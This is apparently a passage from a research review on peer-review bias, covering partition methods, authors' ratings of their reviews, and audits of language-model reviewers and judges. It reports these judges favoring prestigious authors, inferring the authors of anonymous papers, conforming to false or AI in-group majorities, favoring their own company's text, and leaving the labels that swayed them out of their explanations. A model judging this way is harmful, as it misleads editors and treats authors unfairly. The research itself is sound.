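Suppose ten authors compete for four places and are split into two groups of five. Ana is in the first group. Her scores help decide which two papers from the second group get in, but her own paper competes only with the other four in her group, so she can't improve its chances by lying. She could still mark down a paper because she dislikes its author, or agree to trade good scores with someone in the second group.

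The method can also be unfair, because one group may get more than its share of good papers. When ten papers are split at random, the best four are evenly divided only 48% of the time. Otherwise, at least one of the four loses its place to a weaker paper. This matters less in a large pool. With 1,000 papers and 250 places, and reviewers who made no mistakes, only about 2% of the places would go to the wrong papers on average.

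The loss of expertise is harder to avoid, because the best reviewer for a paper may be in the same group as its author. Dhull and colleagues measured this loss with similarity scores, which estimate how well a reviewer's knowledge fits a paper. They compared the total similarity under the partition method with the highest total possible without it. A random split preserves at least half of the highest total on average. When each person reviews k papers, no splitting method can guarantee more than (k + 1)/(2k + 1) of the highest total, which is two thirds for one paper and 57% for three.

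The reason is easiest to see when each person reviews one paper. The best assignment then forms loops. For example, Ana reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Carla's and Carla reviews Ana's. Organizers can put Ana and Ben in different groups, but Carla will share a group with one of them, so one of the three matches must be dropped. Dropping the weakest match loses at most a third of the loop's total match quality. A loop with an even number of people loses nothing, because its members can alternate between the groups.

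These are worst cases, and Dhull and colleagues got much better results with data from ICLR 2018. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress reports that splitting the loops this way lost 3 to 6% of the total similarity, depending on whether each person reviewed one, two or three papers. A random split lost 16 to 19%. The planned split did not make the groups substantially unfair. But similarity scores only estimate expertise, so a 5% loss in similarity does not necessarily make reviews 5% worse.

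Most papers at real conferences have several authors, which makes it harder to split people into groups. If Ana has written one paper with Ben and another with Carla, all three must be in the same group, and long chains of coauthors could make a split impossible. Xu and colleagues found that submissions to ICLR could still be split. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, no method that removes the incentive can always respect reviewers' unanimous preference for one paper over another.

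Stelmakh and colleagues add that reviewers may put in less effort when their rankings can't affect their own work. Nobody has measured whether the method prevents enough cheating to outweigh these drawbacks. It is probably most justified in small contests, such as a grant program with a few dozen applicants who review one another, because reviewers there gain the most from giving a competitor a low score.

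### Authors' ratings of their own reviews

Self-interest can also affect people's judgment when they have nothing to gain. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) asked authors at NeurIPS 2022 to rate the reviews of their own papers on a seven-point scale. The ratings had no effect on the papers or the reviewers. Authors gave much higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance, while people who had not written the paper showed no strong preference.

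Positive reviews might really have been better, so the team looked for pairs of reviews that differed mainly in their verdict. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter, and the two reviews' average ratings from people other than the authors were within a point of each other.

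In these 418 pairs, the author gave the favorable review the higher rating 82% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 79 to 85%). If the verdict made no difference, the expected figure would be 50%. The average gap was 1.41 points. Authors also thought the favorable reviews showed a better understanding of the paper, supported their claims better and gave more constructive feedback.

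This part of the study was not randomized, and authors may have had some good reasons for their ratings. They know their paper well and can tell when a criticism rests on a misreading. They are less likely to notice, or mind, when a favorable reviewer has missed a flaw. A gap this large probably also reflects some partiality. The partition method would not remove it, because these authors were not trying to win anything.

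Some researchers have proposed rewarding reviewers according to how authors rate their reviews. Reviewers could then increase their rewards by recommending acceptance, and perhaps by writing longer reviews. In a separate randomized trial at the same conference, Goldberg and colleagues lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by adding repetition and filler. Reviewers and area chairs who had not handled the papers rated the padded versions 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73.

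## Tests of language-model reviewers with changed author details

Experiments that vary the author's name are easier to run on language models than on people. Huber and colleagues had to invite more than 3,000 researchers to get a few hundred reviews of a single paper. A model that starts each session afresh retains nothing from earlier ones, so researchers can give it the same manuscript thousands of times and change only the author's name. This lets them detect differences far too small to find in a study of people.

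Running a model again on the same paper improves the estimate for that paper but gives no information about others, so an experiment on ten manuscripts is still a small sample of manuscripts, however many scores it produces. These experiments also measure only the model's output, so they can't show whether an editor would ignore the score, use it to decide which papers to read first or let it settle a close call.

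### Ten papers and 402,500 responses

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrowed their design from experiments in which researchers send employers similar résumés under different names. They took ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, on subjects from statistics to microbiology, and attributed each to a single invented author, whose name and affiliation they varied. They used 40 names and four real universities: Harvard, Stanford, and a much less prestigious public university in the same state as each (Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus).

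The team used a July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is now several generations old. As an editor, the model scored each article's quality from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a reviewer, it gave another quality score, wrote comments and recommended acceptance or rejection. The team ran each of these five tasks 50 times for every combination of article, name and university, producing 80,000 responses per task. Articles without an author added 500 responses per task, bringing the total to 402,500.

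| Outcome | Named author compared with no author | Low-prestige university compared with Harvard or Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | 1.3% higher | 1.0% lower |
| Reviewer's quality score | 1.0% higher | 0.6% lower |
| Editor rejects without review | 0.03 points lower | 0.02 points higher (p = 0.17) |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 1.7 points lower | 0.5 points higher (p = 0.045) |

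Naming an author cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. Strictly, this figure applies to a white man at Harvard or Stanford, the reference case in the team's regression. But the estimates imply that the same man at a low-prestige university also did better than no named author, by about 1.2 points.

This result is weaker than the total number of responses suggests. Only 500 recommendations concerned articles without an author, and about 41 of those were rejections. By a rough calculation, chance would typically move the rejection rate by about one point, so the 1.7-point drop could be due to chance. Howell and colleagues report a much smaller margin of error, but they calculated it by grouping responses by author name, and all the responses without a name form a single group.

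The comparison between universities is more reliable because it has 40,000 responses per task on each side. The editor's quality scores were lower for low-prestige universities in the physical, biological and social sciences, and these differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They were small, since a 1% penalty on a score of 85 is less than one point. The effects on rejection were mostly not robust, and none of the differences between universities within a single field was statistically significant.

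Gender and race changed the average quality scores by 0.3% or less. When the team looked at one kind of university or one field at a time, a few small penalties for women and for Black authors remained after the correction. The clearest remaining finding on gender was that a low-prestige affiliation hurt women more than men, with a difference of 1.6 points in recommendations to reject.

All ten articles had passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker papers, but they did not test any.

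To learn what such models associate with these names and universities, the team had another OpenAI model write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. The CVs listed people at Harvard and Stanford as tenured far more often, although tenure is more common at institutions that do less research. They listed 31.1% of the women and 54.6% of the men as tenured, compared with actual rates of 40.8% and 53.7% among full-time American faculty. A reviewer who relied on such beliefs would be practicing inaccurate statistical discrimination. The experiment does not show that GPT-4o-mini did so, since a different model wrote the CVs.

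The experiment shows that the affiliation changed the verdict, but not whether the belief behind the change is accurate. Howell and colleagues argue that the affiliation can't have served as evidence of quality, because the text was identical under every name. But an imperfect judge can have reason to consider an author's record even when two copies of a paper are identical.

### Famous economists and invented CVs

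Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, used more papers and four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.3 70B. They first had the models rate 1,220 economics papers without author names. Papers from lower-ranked journals tended to get lower ratings, so the models could distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones to some extent.

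To test the effect of author details, the team made 27 versions of each of 330 papers. One version was anonymous. Six named a university, either a world-famous one (MIT, Harvard or the London School of Economics) or one in Cape Town, Singapore or Bangkok that is less known for economics. The other 20 named an author, either one of ten leading economists or an invented person with no academic record.

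GPT, Gemma and LLaMA gave higher ratings to papers attributed to top male economists or elite universities than to the same papers without names. Claude's result is unclear, because the abstract omits it from this finding but the introduction reports that all four models favored prominent universities. In favoring the top men, the models may have responded more to fame than to gender, since the five highest-ranked men in economics are probably better known than the five highest-ranked women.

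If a model rates nearly everything highly, impressive author details can't raise its scores much. In the first test, LLaMA's average rating was 5.72 out of 6. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, found the same problem in four other models, which scored abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They added invented CVs to 500 abstracts and the names of famous researchers to 1,000 others. An unimpressive CV lowered scores more often than an impressive CV or a famous name raised them.

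So many abstracts already had top marks that the two researchers looked for gains only among roughly the lowest-scoring tenth and for losses only among the highest-scoring tenth. Abstracts chosen for their high scores have more room to fall than to rise, whatever is added to them. A neutral CV would have shown how much of the drop came from adding any CV at all. The smallest model, Llama3-8B, was the least affected, perhaps because it had learned less about researchers and institutions.

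### Stated ratings and token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. When it comes to the rating, researchers can record the number it writes, or they can average all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

token-probability rating = Σ (rating × probability of that rating)

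Suppose that when a paper lists a famous university, a model's probabilities are 10% for a rating of 5, 70% for a 6 and 20% for a 7. When it lists an obscure university, they are 20%, 70% and 10%. If the model always writes the most probable rating, it writes a 6 both times, but the token-probability ratings are 6.1 and 5.9.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, used both measures on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. They gave each paper one invented author at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities, and compared the ratings for every pairing of a highly ranked university with a lower-ranked one. The table shows the results for accepted papers from five of the nine models tested. The team had no token-probability ratings for the last two models.

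| Model | Stated rating: higher-ranked university wins / lower-ranked wins / tie | Token-probability rating: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 68.6% / 26.6% / 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% / 97.2% | 56.8% / 27.7% / 15.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% / 67.5% | 49.8% / 29.6% / 20.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% / 6.2% / 78.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% / 67.4% | – |

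All nine models favored the higher-ranked universities. Ministral 8B's stated ratings almost always tied, but ratings computed from its token probabilities seldom did and clearly favored the more prestigious universities. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that alignment, the training meant to make models behave well, may hide a bias without removing it.

A simpler explanation is that rounding to a whole number hides any small shift, whatever its cause. If ties are left out, the higher-ranked university won 74% of Ministral's comparisons by stated rating and 72% by token probabilities. The probabilities therefore showed the same preference more often, but not a stronger one. To test the team's explanation, researchers would have to compare a model before and after alignment training.

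The token-probability figures also count a difference of 0.01 points as a win, so they measure how consistent the preference is, not how large. An editor would see only the stated rating, not the probabilities. But chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, according to its probability, so over many papers even a hidden shift in the probabilities would affect the stated ratings.

Changing the university had a modest effect on QwQ 32B's decisions. Its ratings would have moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they listed a higher-ranked university, and 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one.

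Other signs of status also affected ratings. In at least 20 to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, a paper got a higher rating when its author had 100 publications at top venues than when its author had none. The reverse was rare. Papers generally got higher ratings with a senior researcher as author than with an undergraduate. Gender had smaller effects, which differed in direction between models.

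Some reviews mentioned the affiliation. One included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University), and another described the University of Lagos as a sign of possible resource constraints. The lower-ranked group also included the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, and the team matched authors' names to the university's country. Some of the apparent effect of rank may therefore be an effect of country or ethnicity.

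### One sentence about the laboratory

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the largest effects, in *When AI reviews science*. They had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score 100 ICLR 2025 papers from 0 to 10. The papers had no authors' names, but in some runs the team added a sentence to the model's instructions saying the paper came from either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution.

| Model | Change for a world-leading lab | Change for a lesser-known institution |
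|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 points | −0.85 points |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 |

The unflattering sentence lowered the scores of 88% of the papers, including some of the best. The penalty was more than four times the gain for Gemini, about twice the gain for GPT 5.1, and just under three times the gain averaged over both models. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as more than four times the gain, which is true only of Gemini.

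At *Functional Ecology* and the Cosyne conference, showing human reviewers the authors' names mainly raised the scores of favored authors and left other authors' scores about the same. The two models instead mainly lowered the scores of less favored authors. But the only author details the human reviewers saw were names or affiliations, and nobody told them that an author's institution was little known.

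Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author identity. He gave 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 to two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. He presented each paper without author names, with authors at highly ranked universities, and with authors at invented institutions whose names suggested small places.

| Model | No authors | High-prestige affiliation | Low-prestige affiliation |
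|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi also tested whether the models found fewer errors when a paper had prestigious authors. He put 145 errors into 55 of the papers, for example by changing a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. The odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high with prestigious authors as with none (p = 0.19), and 1.04 times as high with obscure ones (p = 0.49). With ordinary instructions, the models found only 12.1% of the errors, so there was little room for the rate to fall.

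### Why the results differ

The studies' effect sizes differ less when they are on the same scale. The table's entry for *Justice in Judgment* is based on the assumption that stated ratings differed by one point whenever they differed.

| Study | What the model learned about the author | Gap between high and low status, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A sentence in its instructions that ranked the institution | 0.88 to 1.06 |
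| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | A name and a real university | About 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Howell and colleagues | A name and a real university | 0.1 or less |
| Alharbi | Affiliations at real top universities or invented small ones | 0.05 to 0.06 |

The differences in Alharbi's study are 0.7 or 0.8% of the score, about the same as the penalties that Howell and colleagues found, but the two papers reach opposite conclusions. An effect of that size is easy to detect with 80,000 responses per task, but in a smaller audit it looks negligible and may be noise.

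The strength of the cue probably explains much of the remaining difference. A model can connect a university's name with a reputation only if it recognizes the name, which it can't do for an institution that doesn't exist. Alharbi acknowledges that his low-prestige condition tested unfamiliar, modest names rather than a known poor reputation. Wang and colleagues stated the reputation in the instructions, where a model may treat it as something it is supposed to use. Their two models were also more advanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the wording.

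Alharbi's models also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models were given only the text, with no authors listed, their average for every group was between 7.0 and 7.2. A model whose scores hardly vary with quality may not vary them much with prestige either.

Small score gaps can still matter when scores are close together. Suppose a conference accepts the 27% of papers with the highest model scores, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Lowering one group's scores by 0.06 points would cut its acceptance rate from 27% to 25%. If the standard deviation were only 0.2 points, the same reduction would cut the rate to 18%.

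None of these experiments shows whether models are more or less biased than people, because none gave the same papers to both. In the finance experiment by Huber and colleagues, replacing a novice's name with a Nobel laureate's lowered the share of human reviewers who recommended rejection by 43 percentage points. The effects on rejection in the model studies are all much smaller. But human reviewers who saw the finance paper without an author's name were split almost evenly, while GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting nearly every paper, so its rejection rate had little room to fall.

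### Choosing one person or one paper

Preferences that hardly change a score can become obvious when a model has to choose. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, every model granted every request, whatever country it came from. The researchers then showed the model two requesters from different countries and let it help only one.

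One test paired each of 80 countries in the Global South, a label for mostly poorer countries, with each of 32 in the Global North. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tended to pick whichever came first.

| Model | Share of choices that went to the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

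The three large models mostly responded to national income. They chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda nearly every time, but seldom favored Qatar or other rich countries that the classification also places in the Global South. When both countries had the same income, the preference was weak or absent. The two small models favored the Global North regardless of income.

Academic status also affected the models' choices. When the requesters were an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor, most models usually chose the PhD candidate. Claude favored the tenured professor when the request was for a CV.

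Deciding who should get a dataset is a different task from judging a manuscript. A professor with one dataset to share might reasonably give it to the person with the fewest alternatives, but an author's poverty is no evidence that a paper is good. The results suggest that models don't treat status the same way in every task. They can't separate the effects of model size, training data and alignment, because the large models in the sample differed from the small ones in all three.

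The influence of prestige is also easier to see when models choose between papers than when they rate them. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that 39.2% of the recommendations from eight models changed when only details such as the venue or institution changed. The venue's prestige mattered more than the institution's. The 39.2% figure doesn't mean that prestige outweighed content in two fifths of cases, because a slight preference can decide a choice between two papers of similar quality even if it would never change a rating by a whole point.

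### Newer models and instructions to be fair

Most of these tests used models from 2024 or 2025. The newest models tested for the effect of an author's name are Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, in Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026). Popov reports that leading economics journals began using the AI tool Refine.ink in 2026 to check submissions before publication. He tested whether a name alone could sway the model behind such a tool by having the three models grade the writing in four of his own short texts, changing only the filename.

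Claude and Gemini gave a text "from Chen" about 0.05 points less on average than the same text "from Sergey", on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT showed no difference. Some differences on individual texts were larger and went in opposite directions. Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points less for a passage from a book. An audit that reports only the average could miss such differences, though four texts are too few to show what causes them. Popov also tried filenames that named an AI as the author.

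The way a text reaches the model can affect its mark far more than the name does. In a small follow-up, Claude gave the exam answer without a name an average mark of 3.56 when Popov sent it through one service, 5.57 when another Claude model passed on the text, and 4.77 when he uploaded it as a file. A journal would therefore need to test the whole system it plans to use, since results for the underlying model may not apply to it.

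Popov's texts were not research papers, and his filenames contained no information about fame or institution. His results therefore don't show whether these newer models still favor prestigious authors.

Telling a model to ignore prestige does not reliably reduce its bias. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, mild instructions to do so backfired in leading models from more than one company. Instructions also reduced the models' mentions of authority faster than they reduced its effect on the models' choices. A journal therefore can't confirm that the instruction has worked by checking whether reviews still mention famous universities. Howell and colleagues cite other high-stakes decisions in which fairness instructions produced superficial or unstable improvements.

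They recommend removing names and affiliations instead. This should be easier to enforce with a model than with people, because the journal controls everything the model reads.

### Recognizing the authors of anonymous papers

Removing the names may not be enough if the model can work out who wrote the paper. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles in their study, although it had no internet access and the articles had appeared after its training data ended. The training data had evidently included earlier versions or news coverage of the work. The team had to change the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognized them, which would be hard for a journal to do for every submission.

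In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested author recognition on a larger scale, using more than 12,000 papers published in 2024 and 2025. They gave models only a paper's title and abstract, along with five possible authors, one of them real. When the other four worked on related topics, Qwen2.5-72B put the real author first 42% of the time and LLaMA3-70B about 40%, compared with 20% for guessing.

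Twenty graduate researchers who tried the same task with five papers each were right only 11% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so something about the task may have misled them, and they are a poor standard for judging the models. Experienced reviewers do much better in their own field. Referees at the *American Economic Review* identified nearly half of the hidden authors without a list to choose from.

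Gloire and Mitra also let the model list several possible authors, adding names until its confidence that the list included the real author was at least 50%. The results depended heavily on who the other candidates were.

| Other candidates | Average number of suspects | Real author among them | Expected if the model had picked that many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84% | 36% |
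| Authors on related topics, from the database Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 62% | 39% |
| Authors on related topics, from the database OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51% | 56% |

With the closest matches, in the last row, the model did no better than chance by this measure. It may mostly have been matching the paper's subject to the author's, which helps less when two people work on the same problem. Gloire and Mitra chose models that they believed had finished training before the papers appeared, but the experience of Howell and colleagues suggests that the models could still have memorized earlier versions.

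Fame does not seem to explain the result, because the model identified a paper's most and least published authors about equally often. A human reviewer who suspects a few people could therefore use a chatbot to narrow the list within seconds, even if the authors are not well known. Neither team tested whether a model's score changes when it identifies an author on its own.

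## Tests of language-model judges for conformity, self-preference and dislike of novelty

A language-model judge can be biased even when the author's name is hidden. It may be swayed by other reviewers' opinions, favor text that it wrote itself, or handle unusual ideas badly. Researchers have mostly tested for these biases with short answers to questions rather than manuscripts, because a question can have a known right answer.

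### Majorities, citations and experts

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same tests to judges from 2024 and 2026. Each judge read a question and two answers and had to pick the better one. In one test, they added a sentence claiming that 60 to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. In another, they attached an invented book, web page or quotation to one answer.

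The second column of the table counts changed verdicts beyond those that changed when the team sent the same prompt twice. The other columns show how often the judge picked the better answer.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by a claimed majority, per 100 | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 62% | 75% | 48% |
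| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 | 71% | 87% | 33% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the majority's answer and answers with citations. The 2026 language models mostly ignored the majority, but they were less likely to choose an answer when it had a citation. Some of the citations were absurd, such as a remark by Nelson Mandela attached to an answer about a bird leaving its nest, so penalizing those answers may have been reasonable. A test with real sources is needed to show whether these judges penalize citations in general.

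The last judge in the table, Perplexity's Decider, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The 2026 language models cost about 37 times as much as decision models, so developers have reason to switch. But the Decider followed the false majority about four times as often as Qwen3.8-27B, the model it was made from. The retraining or the lack of a written explanation may have caused this, but Lukassen and colleagues could not tell which.

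Attributing an answer to an expert can also sway a judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18% toward answers labeled as an expert's, and by 7% toward those labeled as a human's, compared with answers from an unknown source. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested endorsements from four levels of expertise on questions in science, law and medicine, and found that models often departed from their own reasoning depending on the endorser's level of expertise.

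### Following good evidence or a false majority

Deferring to others is reasonable if they are usually right, so a good test of conformity should include majorities that are right as well as wrong. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then told them that other models unanimously disagreed. They measured how often a model kept a right answer when the other models were wrong, and how often it gave up a wrong answer when the others were right.

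When four peers gave wrong answers, the models changed 22.8% of their correct answers to wrong ones on a general-knowledge test, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on questions about obscure facts. Some of the correct answers had been lucky guesses. General-knowledge answers that the models kept when one peer was wrong were probably not guesses, but the models still changed 14.7% of these when four peers were wrong.

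The strongest earlier remedy made models less likely to change their answers, including wrong ones. On the general-knowledge test, it raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers that they corrected by 15.3 points. Asking a model to reason before answering improved both shares, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, but only in subjects where the model could work out the answer itself. A reviewer can check a calculation this way but cannot work out whether a result will matter.

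Models also respond to features of a majority that are not evidence that it is right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. When the researchers assigned the models to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4% if the peers were also blue and 4.2% if they were green. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate without labels halved and most of the effect of the labels disappeared.

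In the same study, models told that they were AI assistants followed a wrong majority of AI assistants 17.4% of the time and a wrong human majority 11.8% of the time. But *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that human experts influence models more than other models do. The two results are compatible if models respond more to a source's expertise than to whether the source is human.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models also conform when the majority's answer is close to their own, but hardly move toward distant answers. Ten peers were generally no more persuasive than five. A judge hesitating between a 6 and a 7 may therefore be easy to sway between those scores, but hard to move to a 2.

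In a test closer to peer review, Preiss and Yang (*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, 2026) asked older open-weight models to score 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, suggesting each of the four scores in turn. The suggested and final scores had a correlation of 0.32 and matched 32% of the time, only slightly more than the 25% expected from a model that ignored the suggestions and always gave a paper the same score. When the suggestion was the human reviewers' own score, the largest model's agreement with them rose from 64% to 84%. An editor who gives a model earlier scores can therefore improve its verdict if those scores are good, but can also pass on any errors in them.

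### Panels that make the same mistakes

Developers often combine several judges, hoping their errors will cancel out, but shared errors remain, as they do with human reviewers. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. In the first row of the table, the judges err independently. In the second, half of each judge's errors come from cases that fool every judge.

| | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
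|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% wrong | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Half of the errors shared | 10% wrong | 5.8% | 5.0% |

No number of judges can bring the second row below 5%, because on the trick cases the vote is unanimous and wrong.

To describe how much independent evidence a panel provides, researchers use a standard formula:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges of the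 same quality would have reached about 94%.

More capable judges still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

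A mixed panel of six frontier models and five weaker ones had 3.8 effective votes. It was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier models on these questions (91.5% against 93.3%), although it did better on safety questions (71.3% against 68.0%). Weaker judges add both independence and errors, so the number of effective votes does not predict a panel's accuracy.

Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online products, 21 versions of judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat each judge alone. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so choosing judges from different companies may help. However, Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from the same company and those from different ones.

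Some errors that judges share may be mistakes in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model had made with high confidence. Three language models repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. But in one set of 12 such errors, the two human raters had disagreed about six, and the key used the average of their ratings, rounded up.

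Discussion can also make agreement look stronger than it is. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internals of four models after they had switched to a unanimous majority's answer. In three of them, the researchers could still detect the premise behind the original answer. This resembles the human panels whose members came to agree more with each other but not with other panels.

### Whether judges favor their own text

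Self-preference is a language-model judge's tendency to favor its own text or text like it. The judge might recognize its own writing, or it might favor a familiar style regardless of who wrote the text. Its own text might also be better, in which case preferring it is not a bias.

Questions with checkable answers help test whether a judge prefers its own answer because that answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), judges sometimes preferred their own answer even when it was wrong. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more inclined to favor the wrong answers they did give. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

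However, a model is likely to be a poor judge of questions it gets wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often a judge preferred another model's wrong answer. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better answer. This was only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so most of the apparent self-preference was poor judgment.

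The team repeated four earlier studies, mostly with models from 2024 or before. On average, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges still favored their own answers. The method could remove a little real self-preference, because a judge that likes a familiar style may also like it in other models' answers.

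Popov tested newer models and separated their preference for a text from their preference for its label. He had three companies' models write 90 texts from 30 briefs, then had a model from each company grade every text under eight different filenames. The table shows the effects in points out of 10, and an asterisk marks the one that is not statistically significant.

| Judge | Own company's text, with a neutral filename | Own company's name instead of a rival's, on the same text | An AI's name instead of a person's, on the same text |
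|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02* | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

The first column compares each score with a prediction based on how strict the judge was with other companies' texts and how the other judges rated the writer. GPT and Gemini favored their own company's writing, while Claude marked its own company's writing down. Telling the judges who wrote a text affected scores less than the text itself did, so self-preference does not seem to depend on being told. The experiment doesn't show whether the judges recognized the writing or just liked its style.

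On four texts that Popov had written himself, naming the judge as the author had a small and inconsistent average effect on its ratings. Claude's ratings under its own label ranged from 0.56 points lower than under a rival's label on one text to 0.75 points higher on another. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also used false labels, for example telling Gemini 3.1 Pro that another model's choice of story elements was its own. Those labels also biased ratings in both directions.

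These preferences can affect rankings of models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel of four judges and a panel in which one judge came from the same family as one of the candidates. Favoritism does not explain all of this difference, since removing one family from a balanced panel changed 2.2 to 13.4% of outcomes.

### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

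Reviewers who use language models might favor authors who also use them, if the models favor text like their own. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this effect in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated from word choice how much of each text a model had written, and counted the text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

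At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, on a 10-point scale, and scored other papers 0.25 points higher. The 0.38-point gap may not all be favoritism, because the AI-assisted papers were weaker on average. In comparisons between the two kinds of review of the same paper, the gap fell to 0.10 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

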